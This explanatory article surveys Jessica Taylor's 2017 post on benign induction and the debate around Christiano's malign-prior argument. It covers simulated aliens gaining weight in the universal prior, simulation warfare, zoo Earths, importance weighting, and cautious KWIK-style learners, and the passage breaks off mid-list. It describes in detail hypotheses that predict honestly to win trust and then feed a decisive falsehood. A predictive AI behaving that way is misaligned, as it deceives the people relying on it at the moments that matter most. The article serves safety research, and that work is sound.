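# Jessica Taylor's 2017 post on making induction benign

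## The task Taylor sets, and why the universal prior may fail at it

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* is a short, informal post that Jessica Taylor published in 2017 on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for theoretical AI safety research. It is about how to design a trustworthy inductor, a system that receives a sequence of bits and predicts the next ones. Theorists described an ideal inductor in the 1960s. No computer can run it, but it would eventually learn any pattern that a computer can generate, because it weighs every possible program as a hypothesis about where the bits come from. Some of those programs simulate whole universes, and some of the universes may contain intelligent beings with an interest in what the inductor predicts. An inductor is malign if agents inside its hypotheses can shape its predictions for their own ends,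 and benign if they cannot. Taylor assumes that the ideal inductor is malign and considers several possible repairs in turn.

Taylor was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and led its research programme on using advanced machine learning safely. The post was out by 15 March, when MIRI (2017) listed it as new research in its newsletter. Taylor says it came out of conversations with "Scott, Critch, and Paul". Paul is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose argument is the post's starting point. Critch is Andrew Critch, a research fellow at MIRI. Scott is almost certainly Scott Garrabrant, who had worked with Critch and Taylor on the theory of mathematical uncertainty that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) presented in *Logical Induction*.

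### A person in a sealed room

In Taylor's test case, people build an inductor and give it a prefix, x, which is a string of bits from some sensor. The next bits will come from a person who sits in a sealed room and thinks for a year, and the prefix contains enough evidence for a good inductor to work that out. The person's output does go into the inductor at the end of the year, but the people outside ask for the prediction at the start and act on it then. If the inductor predicts well, they get the results of a year's thought immediately. Taylor concedes that this is probably not the best way to use an inductor, only a convenient one for showing the problem.

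The delay matters because a weather forecaster who cheats is caught the next morning, while here people learn the truth a year after they have acted. If the predicted message persuades them to do something irreversible, they learn the truth too late for it to help.

### The universal prior and its guarantee

The ideal inductor rests on the universal prior, a probability distribution over strings of data that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. Fix a programming language, and let ℓ(p) be the length of a program p in bits. Then

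M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. To predict whether the next bit b will be 0 or 1, the inductor takes the ratio M(xb)/M(x), which is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that go on to print b. Suppose that only two programs are left that print x, one of 100 bits that continues with a 1 and one of 103 bits that continues with a 0. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one, and the inductor gives the 1 a probability of 8/9. (In the full version some programs print x and then nothing more, so the two probabilities can fall short of 1, and one rescales them.)

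No computer can calculate these predictions exactly. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a short proof that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, a computer can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 1/2.

The inductor is uncomputable, but it has a strong guarantee. M is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, so it assigns any string at least w times the probability that a hypothesis of weight w assigns it. Sterkenburg takes logarithms to bound the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a predictor assigned to what actually happened. Over the whole sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most −log w. If the true source of the data takes K bits to describe, its weight is about 2^(−K), so the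 excess is at most about K bits however long the sequence runs. Solomonoff had a similar result for expected error, in which the squared differences between the inductor's probability and the true one at each step have an expected sum of at most about 0.35 K.

The guarantee limits only the total loss, so it still allows a single disastrous error. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that at the decisive moment the hypotheses predicting a false bit have a thousand times the weight of those predicting the true one. The inductor then gives the true bit a probability of 1/1001, and its loss at that step is about 10 bits. If the true source takes 8 million bits to describe, the guarantee allows about 800,000 errors of this size. It does not limit when they happen or how much each one harms the people relying on the inductor.

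This point came up again in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), a post by Cole Wyeth, a former sceptic about malign priors. One commenter thought the error bound would keep a predictor reliable. Another replied that an agent inside the predictor can wait as long as it likes before making a false prediction that serves its interests, and talked of paying $400 for a post that showed otherwise. Wyeth finds some reassurance in a counting argument. Only a few moments in history have short descriptions, so decisive moments with short descriptions become rare over time, and the inductor should eventually learn that nobody interferes at them. But this may take many years, which doesn't help the people outside the sealed room.

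### Christiano's argument

This shows only that the guarantee leaves a gap. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that consequentialists would be likely to exploit it. In this debate, "consequentialist" means only an agent that acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers. His argument goes as follows.

1. Very short programs contain universes. Christiano expected that Turing machines (simple model computers) with only two to four internal states could run a rich physics.
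2. If such a universe runs for long enough, consequentialists probably appear somewhere in it and spread, until they control most of it.
3. A program that simulates a universe must also have a rule for turning some part of it into output, such as "print the state of this cell at every thousandth tick". Inhabitants who understand their physics can work out which of these rules are shortest, and take control of the places where those rules would read.
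4. They have a reason to do so. If someone elsewhere makes decisions with the universal prior, whoever controls part of the prior has a hand in the decisions. The price may be a few small regions of space.
5. To gain weight they must first predict well. They study what other civilizations are like, work out where an inductor guides an important decision, and write out the data that such an inductor would receive. Their program therefore survives as the real data come in.
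6. At a moment that matters to them, they write something false.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains why a program that predicts honestly and then cheats need not be longer than one that just predicts honestly. The program's text contains only some physics and a rule for reading it. The plan to cheat adds no length because the inhabitants of the simulated world think of it for themselves.

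Xu also gives an example of how the shortest program can be an indirect one. He imagines a version of Python in which the programmer must type every character ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything in it is to type out the one command that runs ordinary Python code, then write the rest in ordinary Python. This bypasses any safety features of the modified language. The shortest program for the bits from our sensor might likewise work by simulating somebody else's universe.

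### The anthropic update

The detour may be shorter than the plain hypothesis, "run the physics of our universe and read this sensor", because the plain hypothesis has to specify the sensor. Our universe is very large, so it takes many bits to pick out one planet, one device on it and the way that device encodes its readings.

The aliens have a shortcut called the anthropic update, which means drawing inferences about a string from the fact that it is being fed to an inductor with a particular prior to inform an important decision. They care only about strings used this way, so they divide their bets among those alone. According to Taylor, the original problem is that the aliens can make this update but Solomonoff's inductor cannot make it on its own.

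Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the plain hypothesis needs 100 bits for the laws of physics and 300 to find the sensor, or 400 in all. Suppose also that the aliens' universe and its readout rule take 200 bits, and that the aliens divide their efforts evenly among 2^40 strings that feed important decisions, including ours. Picking out our string takes another 40 bits, so the aliens' hypothesis needs 240 bits and outweighs the plain one by a factor of 2^160. Christiano argued more generally that, over all the places where people use the prior for something important, no distribution can predict better on average than the true distribution of the strings that turn up there, which the aliens try to copy.

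Why can the inductor not do this for itself? Wyeth's explanation is that Solomonoff's formula treats the data as the output of a program and contains nothing about a device that sits in the world and reads them. As far as the formula goes, the bits might as well describe the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. Beings who want to influence decisions ignore stars and dust. (Taylor's first repair, a naturalized inductor that treats itself as a physical thing in the world it predicts, aims at exactly this gap.)

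Xu guessed at the sizes involved. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, can carry out any computation, and hobbyists have programmed it in as little as 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a readout rule. That makes 16 bytes, which he widens to a range of 10 to 1,000 for a universe with agents. Any program that fits the data must also account for the facts of the decision: that someone is using the universal prior, that the matter is important, and which programming language defines the prior. He reckons these take a million bytes or more, which leaves ample room to specify a universe whose inhabitants care about this decision. He also guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that suits a given set of aliens, and that one decision in a thousand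 is important. Aliens who ignore the other universes and decisions save between 30 and 40 bits.

The figure for the starting pattern is the weakest of these. Eight bytes describe an 8-by-8 block of cells, and Xu, who says he is no expert, gives no example of such a block that leads to life. Still, even large mistakes would not close the gap between 1,000 bytes and a million. More seriously, the million bytes do not measure the aliens' advantage. The aliens too must single out this decision from all the others, and their advantage depends on how many fewer bytes they need to do so than their rivals.

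### Can the aliens find the output?

Step 3 drew the most detailed attack. About five years after Christiano's post, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen pictured the universal prior as a collection of Turing machines. The aliens live on a machine's work tapes, where it does its calculations, and the predictions go to a separate output tape, which the machine writes but never reads. Nothing on the output tape can affect the aliens' world, so they have no way to learn about it, and for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation there is an equally short one that writes a 0. In one of Cohen's examples, the aliens know everything about their machine except its 80 output instructions, each of which may be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". That leaves 3^80 (about 10^38) equally likely possibilities, so aliens who build a beacon at some special spot can only guess how it will affect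 the output. Cohen added that if the aliens believe their world lasts only as long as its output matches somebody's data, they would expect a deliberate false prediction to end it.

Christiano answered that the same ignorance counts against the plain hypothesis. No simple output instruction happens to read a camera on Earth. A program that reads one must find the magnetized patch of a hard drive on a moving planet, which takes many extra instructions. The comparison is therefore between the readout rules that happen to land on a camera, which wasn't designed to be read this way, and the rules that land on something an advanced civilization built to be read. Such a civilization can put its message into the most energetic events in its universe, into star-sized clumps of matter, or into a vast number of places at once, and only a few rules need to land on it. The symmetry between 0 and 1 halves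 the chances of both hypotheses, so it cancels out. A wrong guess about which is which doesn't harm the civilization's plan either, because it encodes the whole prefix and then the bit it wants. A program that swaps 0 and 1 gets the prefix wrong too, and the inductor discards it.

This reply seems right about relative weight, which is all that the ratio M(xb)/M(x) depends on. Another of Cohen's objections holds up better. If the anthropic update is so useful, a short program could make it directly, without aliens, by sampling from the universal prior and keeping only strings that matter to someone's decision. That program would predict as well as the aliens do, with no eventual betrayal. Christiano thought it would be long, because it is hard to describe a programming language within itself. Cohen thought the aliens face the same overhead, and offered rough estimates. He gave the direct program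 30 bits. For the aliens he needed 18 for them to evolve, 18 for the output not to have begun before then, 40 for a good guess at the readout, 15 for the decision to take part and 5 for the final betrayal. That is 96 bits, and the difference of 66 would make the benign program about 10^20 times heavier.

Christiano objected that the fair comparison is with a program that scans many possible worlds for patterns that somebody built to be found, which should be easier to specify than a scan for important decisions. Cohen agreed that this would save a good number of bits, and his first impression was that the two scans were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Even 8 bits is a factor of 256 in prior weight, enough to decide who controls the prediction, and neither of them had a way to measure the difference.

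Christiano said his main uncertainty about the broader question was whether the aliens would bother to try. One critic argued that they would gain little, since many civilizations with opposed aims would compete for the same influence. Christiano answered that if few of them try, the influence is large and worth seeking, and if many try, the prior is already malign. Wyeth adds that the aliens must evolve early, have computing power to spare and care a great deal about other mathematically possible worlds. He no longer finds an obvious flaw in the logic, but he guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

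### Can the aliens understand the prior at all?

LessWrong's index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on the debate from 2018 to 2025. In one of them, from August 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a difficulty that earlier critics had not addressed. No program can compute the universal prior, so aliens inside a program cannot calculate it or simulate anyone who does. But step 5 has them searching for the places where people use it.

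Perhaps, then, the aliens look for people who use a computable approximation of the universal prior. Nostalgebraist saw two problems with this. First, the approximation must include the aliens' own program among its hypotheses, or they cannot influence it. Simulating its users therefore means simulating themselves, and the simulation runs more slowly than they live, since the simulator is only one part of their world. By the time the simulation reaches the moment of readout, that moment is in their own past. Second, anyone who builds a practical predictor will favour fast programs, as the speed prior does, and a program that works through the history of a universe before it prints a bit is very slow.

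The best answer is that the aliens may not need to simulate anything. A commenter compared them to one of ten experts whom a government consults. The expert can guess how officials will choose whom to trust, and can tailor his advice to that, without building a copy of the government. Christiano had already told Cohen that he was concerned with systems that reason abstractly about what the universal prior would predict, and that he did not imagine anyone running all these programs. The aliens can reason abstractly too. The same commenter pointed out that the argument doesn't depend on uncomputability either, since it also works for a finite set of programs that all halt, so long as some of them contain universes with clever agents.

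Nostalgebraist was not satisfied, because in some physical problems a tiny correction changes the result greatly. An engineer who leaves out the thin layer of slow air next to an aeroplane's wing, for example, gets the forces on the wing wrong. The aliens' rough model of the inductor contains a rougher model of the aliens, which contains a rougher model still, and no one has shown that the series converges to anything the aliens could use. Another commenter suspected that in a consistent version of the story the aliens could send only random noise. Others disagreed, pointing out that players in ordinary games reason about one another's reasoning and still arrive at definite moves. Several of them said that settling the matter would require a formal model, which none of them had.

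## Building in the anthropic update, and how simulations defeat it

If the aliens win because they can make the anthropic update and the inductor cannot, an inductor that also makes the update might fix the problem. Taylor suggests this repair first, in one sentence that begins with "possibly", and calls such an inductor a naturalized variant of Solomonoff induction.

### An inductor that looks for itself

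This problem was already known as naturalized induction. Bensinger, in *Naturalized Induction*, defines it as building a predictor that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world. The opposite is a Cartesian inductor, which assumes a strict boundary between itself and its surroundings. Solomonoff's inductor is the standard example.

Solomonoff's inductor looks for programs that print the prefix x. A naturalized inductor looks for a description of a world, then for the inductors in that world that have received x, and predicts what they will receive next. In the invented example from the previous section, the plain hypothesis needed 400 bits, 300 of them to find the sensor. The aliens' hypothesis needed 240, only 40 of them to pick our string from a shortlist of important ones. If the inductor can use the same shortlist, the plain hypothesis's 300 bits also fall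 to 40. It then needs 140 bits in total and outweighs the aliens' hypothesis by a factor of 2^100.

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, described another weakness of Cartesian inductors to Filan (2022) in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. The AI might hypothesize that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss this at once, because it requires a law of nature that mentions one particular camera. But a Cartesian inductor describes the world in terms of its own data, where "all pixels black" is a very short phrase, so it hardly penalizes the hypothesis.

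### Shortcuts to the same end

Two other proposals aim at the same result with less new theory. One is Cohen's program, which makes the anthropic update directly. If the program is short enough, the universal prior does not need to be redesigned because it already contains the remedy. Christiano doubted that a program could describe the prior that briefly.

The other proposal changes how the inductor counts a hypothesis's length. A commenter on Taylor's post, probably Kosoy, suggested letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code without adding much to their length. "Find the place in spacetime where this source code runs" then becomes a short instruction. The designers might also supply models of physics, or even the bridge rules that translate a physical description of the world into the data the agent receives, so that using them adds less length. This partly answers Christiano,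 since the designers now provide the part that needed a long description. The commenter hoped only to make the true hypothesis roughly as probable as the malicious ones, and proposed a separate method for acting safely while both remain.

The proposal needs an inductor with source code. Kosoy told Filan that AIXI, an ideal agent built on Solomonoff induction, is uncomputable, so its source code would be infinitely long.

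### Kosoy's physicalist agents

In late 2021 Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of naturalized induction that also has the agent search for its own source code. "Infra-Bayesian" means the agent works with sets of probability distributions and prepares for the worst distribution in each. "Physicalism" means its hypotheses describe the world from a bird's-eye view, without bridge rules. Each hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs.

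The agent locates itself in such a world using a test that Kosoy illustrated with a red room. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent takes its own program, with "red room" as the input, and compares the case where the program's answer is to lift the left hand with the case where it is to lift the right. If the physical world would look different in the two cases, then the world is running that program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room.

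Kosoy offers this as an answer to malign priors. She told Filan that the aliens have an advantage because their bridge rules are simple. They write their data where it is easy to read, which might save them 100 bits. A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rules, so the aliens lose this advantage. She also conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe must come to agree. If so, an AI could not conclude that it lives in a simulation while its users, with the same evidence, conclude that they do not.

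The conjecture had no proof at the time of the interview, and Kosoy and Appel had not yet written out the simplicity prior that their theory needs. Under the theory, an agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations, so it must regard the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome, though people can easily imagine worse ones. About a year after publication, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and reported little progress on its open problems.

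In an exchange with Christiano, Kosoy said that malign hypotheses would survive under physicalism but would lose their astronomical advantage. Christiano agreed that they would lose one advantage but thought they would keep another, since aliens still gain by concentrating on influential decisions. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one could not, and they did not settle the point.

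### Simulation warfare

Even a good naturalized inductor would consider every inductor that has received x, including any that aliens have built to receive it. This allows what Taylor calls simulation warfare.

In Christiano's argument, the aliens lived in their own simple universe and had to work out where a program would read its output. Here they can live in our universe, too far away to reach us, and they need only ordinary engineering. They guess which prefixes inductors on other planets are likely to receive, then build their own naturalized inductors and give them a guessed prefix followed by bits that the aliens choose. Those bits might be a message that would persuade its readers to hand over control of their affairs.

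The aliens never send anything to the humans' inductor. But that inductor predicts from the prefix x alone, and many of the aliens' inductors have received x too. If most inductors with this prefix then receive the aliens' message, that message is the best prediction.

For example, suppose one natural inductor has received the prefix x and aliens run 1,000 others, each with a 0.1 chance of having received the same prefix. On average, 100 of them match. An inductor that counts all the candidates equally therefore assigns a probability of 100/101, or about 99%, to being run by aliens. This assumes that the aliens exist, care about decisions in places they cannot reach, and can guess x, and that equal counting is right.

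Competition among the aliens would not fix the prediction. If ten civilizations with ten different messages split the 100 matching inductors equally, each message would get about 10% and the true one would still get 1%.

A real sensor record is long and noisy, so the chance of guessing x exactly would be far below 0.1. But a natural inductor was just as unlikely to receive those exact random bits, so the noise counts equally against both explanations. Suppose the aliens imitate natural records well enough that each of their inductors is a tenth as likely as a natural one to receive x. If they run 1,000 inductors for every natural one, the odds are again 100 to 1, however long x is.

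The counting is more open to dispute. Taylor says the attack works "under reasonable anthropic theories". These theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world can differ a great deal. Suppose the aliens make a single guess and use it in all 1,000 machines, so that there is a 0.1 chance that all of them match and a 0.9 chance that none do. One theory weights each possible world by the number of inductors it contains in one's own position, and still gives 100/101. Another first fixes the probability of each world, then divides it among the inductors there, and gives about 10%.

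Kosoy's theory does not count copies. She pointed out to Filan that no clear line separates two computers from one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or one with thicker wires. In her theory an agent with a given history either exists or does not, so 1,000 alien machines have no more effect than one. But even one may cause trouble, because the same program then runs in the world with both continuations of x, and a pure predictor needs some other reason to favour the true one.

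### Zoo Earths

Taylor accepts it is plausible that the inductor might be able to tell that simulated people are "not real" and count only the inductors that real people use. This would not stop the aliens, because they do not have to simulate anyone. They could use some of the universe's many galaxies to hold real planets that resemble the ones where life evolves naturally. On such a "zoo" Earth, a real person sits in the sealed room and thinks for a year. When an important decision depends on the result, the aliens' nanobots influence what the person says. If there are more zoo Earths than natural ones, the inductor will receive the aliens' message on most physical Earths.

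A test for real people does not help here, since the people are real. The interference comes later, so x contains no trace of it. The aliens also don't have to reproduce our Earth in particular. As with the noisy sensor, it is enough for their planets to produce records like those of natural planets, with about the same frequency.

Zoos require far more matter than simulations. Taylor relies on the large number of galaxies and does not estimate the resources the zoos would need or how many natural Earths they must outnumber.

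### Is the inductor making a mistake?

One commenter on Taylor's post argued that if you believe aliens have made copies of you that will see something strange in the next hour, it is rational to take seriously the possibility that you are one of the copies.

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) makes the same point with a story that doesn't involve the universal prior. Humanity has a superintelligent Oracle that always tries to predict honestly. A neighbouring alien civilization demands territory. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and if they give in. By any ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war, and fighting is the better choice.

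The Oracle, however, reasons that distant civilizations could easily simulate millions of Oracles at moments like this one, so it is probably in a simulation itself. The simulators probably want to influence real Oracles that reason this way, and the Oracle then estimates what outcome they prefer. In the story, the neighbours' values happen to be more common among civilizations than human values, so the simulators probably favour the neighbours. The Oracle advises surrender because such simulators would show a simulated Oracle an approving President if it advised surrender and a disapproving one if it advised war.

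Matolcsi has two objections to this. First, the Oracle and the humans have different evidence. The simulation that needs the least compute contains only the Oracle and what it observes, so the Oracle has good reason to suspect it is in one. A farmer whose land goes to the enemy has much less reason, because nobody who wanted only to influence Oracles would simulate his life in detail. This difference disappears on a zoo Earth, since the farmer is there too.

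The second fault remains, and Matolcsi considers it the more important. The Oracle reports probabilities, but much more depends on the decision in the real world than in a small simulation. Matolcsi applies this to the writing of the post itself, alone in a small room, and sees a decent chance that the scene is a brief simulation that will end with a thank-you message in the sky. Matolcsi would still turn down a $100 bet on seeing it, because money is worthless in a simulation that is about to end. (Importance weighting, Taylor's next repair, tries to build this consideration into the inductor.)

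Wyeth used to think there was no mistake. If the universal prior gives simulators substantial weight, he reasoned, then so should we, and "it's not really an attack at all". He changed his mind somewhat in 2025, after talking to Kosoy, Garrabrant and others at a conference. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* argues that Solomonoff induction does not expect to be running on a computer. Evidence that it is running on one is therefore very surprising, and a world whose inhabitants deliberately send data to such machines would explain that evidence. Wyeth compares this to arguing that you were far more likely to be a rock than a thinking being, so a thinking creator must have wanted you to exist.

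But simulation warfare works even on a naturalized inductor, which does not make the mistake Wyeth describes. If the aliens run most of the inductors with this prefix, the odds it assigns may be correct. The people outside the sealed room go wrong when they act on the most likely message without considering how much is at stake in each possibility.

### How much do the copies weigh?

Zoo Earths are a problem for the original universal prior as well. Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent contributor to LessWrong. Predictoria is a universe where people rely on an inductor, and Adversaria is one where a civilization wants to influence them. For simplicity, both have the same laws of physics, P, and differ only in their starting conditions. Adversaria builds a trillion physical reconstructions of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots. If K stands for the length of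 the shortest program that describes something, the two descriptions are:

- the real planet: K(P) + K(Predictoria's start, given P) + K(pointer to the planet)
- one reconstruction: K(P) + K(Adversaria's start, given P) + K(pointer to the reconstruction)

As in Xu's argument, the aliens' technology and plans add nothing to the length. Wei Dai concludes that each reconstruction has about the same weight as the real planet, so a trillion of them outweigh it. This assumes that civilizations like Predictoria's fairly often become like Adversaria's. The reconstructions also don't run out as real data come in, because Adversaria can stop each one some time after interfering with it and use the resources to start another from a later, undisturbed state of Predictoria.

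According to a reply in the comments on Wyeth's post, a trillion simulations do not get a trillion times the weight of one. Whether that is right depends on how many bits it takes to point to each simulation. Suppose a short instruction leads to the place where Adversaria keeps all its reconstructions. Picking out one of a trillion then takes another 40 bits, which divides each one's weight by about a trillion and cancels the gain from running so many. Wei Dai's factor applies only if a reconstruction is about as hard to point to as any other planet, so that whoever owns more planets has more weight.

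Wyeth also argues that the aliens' advantage cannot be very large. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so a program for Adversaria's physics is also a compact way to specify what intelligence is. A rival hypothesis could use this specification to find the intelligent beings in our universe, and through them our sensor. It would need only a few more bits than the aliens' hypothesis. Nobody has worked out the length of this rival hypothesis, or of Cohen's direct program, which it resembles.

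Wyeth lists several further obstacles for the aliens. Intelligence has to evolve in Adversaria, because a program that had to define intelligence would be longer than one that pointed directly to our planet. Several Adversarias might have to coordinate, although they may find it hard to reason about one another. Predictoria must be computable, preferably simple, and able to reason about Adversaria. These obstacles are part of why he guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

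Many of Wyeth's obstacles disappear when the aliens share our universe and the target is a naturalized inductor. The aliens don't need simple physics or an early start, and they only have to care about distant parts of this universe, not about other mathematical worlds. They must still spend resources on their machines or planets, imitate natural records well and deal with rivals. Wyeth's guess about the universal prior therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who uses a naturalized inductor instead.

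## Weighting inductors by importance, and acting safely when hypotheses disagree

A single natural Earth will have more influence over the universe than a single zoo Earth, presumably because its people may settle the space around them, while a zoo's surroundings already belong to the aliens. As a second repair, Taylor therefore considers an importance-weighted inductor, which gives an inductor more weight if its users' decisions affect a large part of the universe.

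In the earlier example of 100 alien inductors and one natural one, counting every inductor equally gave the aliens a share of about 99%. Suppose the natural inductor now counts as 1 and each alien inductor as one millionth. The alien inductors together count as 0.0001, so their share falls to about 0.01%. The aliens would need a million matching inductors to reach a 50% share.

The designers must decide in advance what makes a part of the universe important. In Taylor's example, humans could live more easily in some regions of space than in others, so inductors near those regions should count for more. If the designers' metric is wrong, the aliens can look for a worthless region that it rates highly and give their zoo Earths access to it. If each alien inductor then counts as 0.1, the 100 of them count as 10, and the aliens' share is 10/11, or about 91%.

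People normally learn which regions are habitable by induction, generalizing from what they observe of the universe. Here the inductor needs that information before anyone can trust its first prediction. Taylor compares this to acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate each do what the other wants, expecting the other to do the same. Someone who makes such a deal without knowing which parts of space they value may give up something valuable for something worthless. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor is pessimistic about getting the metric right before doing any induction, and reports that Christiano was too.

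### Using a utility function instead

The commenter who proposed the source-code shortcut, probably Kosoy, replied that an agent with the correct utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, needs no handwritten importance metric. Such an agent may believe it is 99% likely to be on a zoo Earth. But if its choices matter a million times more on a natural Earth, it weighs a 1/101 chance of affecting one unit of value against a 100/101 chance of affecting a millionth of a unit. The expected value at stake is 10,000 times larger in the first case, so the agent acts as if it were on the natural Earth. The arithmetic is the same as in importance weighting, but the weights come from the agent's values. The aliens gain nothing from access to a worthless region, because the correct utility function gives that region no value.

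The commenter conceded that this only moves the problem, since someone still has to give the agent the correct utility function. One possible method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a teacher's goals by watching the teacher. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, reports that engineers had used it to fly autonomous helicopters at a human level. But the system learns values through its predictions about the teacher, so aliens who control those predictions also control the values. The system might predict that the teacher will behave like an ordinary person for years and then start working for the aliens, and conclude that the teacher wanted to do this all along. Taylor agreed that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem.

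### Two tiers

The commenter then divided the problem into two tiers. The first is to make the true hypothesis roughly as probable as the malicious ones, which is the purpose of the source-code proposal. The second is to act well while both still have substantial weight.

Acting safely when hypotheses disagree depends on weighting inductors by importance, because the disagreement only shows up as uncertainty when the hypotheses have comparable weights. In the invented example at the start, the aliens' hypothesis outweighed the plain one by a factor of 2^160. An agent in that position would be almost certain of the aliens' prediction and would see no reason for caution.

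For the second tier, the commenter considered what the agent believes about the teacher's behaviour at each moment. The agent is confident when the true and malicious hypotheses agree and uncertain when they disagree. They cannot disagree all the time, because a malicious hypothesis loses weight whenever the agent sees the teacher do something it did not predict. The attackers would presumably save their false predictions for late moments, so watching the teacher for a long time beforehand would not protect the agent. Instead, when inferring what the teacher wants, the agent would heavily discount the moments at which the hypotheses disagree.

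The agent would then learn the teacher's instrumental goals, which are things wanted as a means to something else. Suppose the teacher is a doctor who hopes to cure a disease within ten years, and the hypotheses agree about the next month but not about what follows. The agent could learn that the doctor wants a working laboratory and accurate data this month without knowing their ultimate purpose. Taylor thought this was a decent approach for people who are content with instrumental goals and plan to bootstrap, using a limited system to help build a better one.

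Caution is less useful in the case of the person in the sealed room, because the hypotheses disagree about the bits that people want the inductor to predict. A cautious inductor would not predict the message, so the people outside would have to wait the year. They would be safe from manipulation but would lose the benefit they built the inductor for.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, another 2017 post, develops a related idea formally. Its agent can hand any decision to an advisor who knows the environment and what is valuable in it. Under strong assumptions about the advisor, and if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, an agent that plans far enough ahead obtains most of the achievable value. This holds for any prior, so the method should give some protection against aliens who control part of the prior. But the prior affects how fast the agent learns, and the post leaves for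 future work how much damage an attacker could do in the meantime.

### Saying "I don't know"

Taylor likened the second tier to KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define it as a kind of game. An adversary picks the true rule from a set of hypotheses that the learner knows, then presents one input after another. For each input, the learner must either:

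- give an answer within ε of the true one, where ε is a small margin of error that both sides know in advance, or
- say "I don't know", and then see the true answer or a noisy observation of it.

The learner loses the game if any answer falls outside the margin. It must keep its probability of losing below a set level and limit how often it outputs "I don't know".

A simple method works if the set of hypotheses is finite and the observations contain no noise. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If they all agree about a new input, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it says "I don't know", sees the true answer and discards the hypotheses that were wrong. This removes at least one hypothesis each time, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

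Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old story in which the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to recognize brightness. A KWIK learner might start with two hypotheses, "the user cares about the type of tank" and "the user cares about brightness". Both imply the same label for a Soviet tank in sunshine, so the learner outputs that label. They disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the learner outputs "I don't know" and a person supplies the label. That label eliminates the brightness hypothesis, and the learner needs no more labels after that.

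The same method would catch a malicious hypothesis that predicts correctly for a million bits and then predicts falsely. If the true hypothesis is also in the set, the two disagree at the first false prediction, so the learner asks for the true bit and discards the malicious hypothesis, and the aliens gain nothing by waiting longer. Solomonoff's guarantee allows a limited number of errors at unpredictable times, whereas a KWIK learner asks a limited number of questions at unpredictable times, which is much less dangerous.

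Avoiding errors this way can require far more data. Li and colleagues consider rules that are true only when certain conditions all hold, where the learner doesn't know which of n possible conditions matter. A learner that may guess can find the rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to ask on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. With 40 possible conditions, the guessing learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may have to ask about a million questions.

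KWIK learning also assumes realizability, meaning that the true rule is among the hypotheses. If it isn't, all the remaining hypotheses may agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will give that answer confidently. In a 2016 talk, which became MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor called this assumption one of the framework's main problems, because no system can hold a complete hypothesis about the actual universe. Another was that the method worked only for very simple kinds of hypothesis.

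Taylor was trying out a different assumption, called a grain of truth. Under this assumption, the system's prior over possible rules gives every rule at least 1/k of the probability that the correct prior gives it, for some number k. Initial results suggested that a system could then do well and avoid catastrophes in at least some cases.

### Imitating a person and asking when in doubt

Later work proved guarantees of this kind for a much wider range of hypotheses. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that imitates a human demonstrator and can ask the demonstrator to choose an action at any step. (Cohen is the critic who doubted that aliens could find the output of their own program.) The system's hypotheses are models of the demonstrator, which may be probabilistic. They can form any set that one could list, even an infinite one, such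 as all programs of a certain kind, weighted by length as in the universal prior.

At each step, the imitator ranks the models by current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the designers choose. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

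For example, suppose the imitator has kept two models. One gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. If a malicious model gives B a probability of 1 while the true model gives A a probability of 1, both minimums are zero and the imitator always asks.

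Three of the paper's theorems matter most here. Let w be the prior weight of the true model.

- The true model stays among the kept ones forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. If α is a thousandth of w, this is 99.9%.
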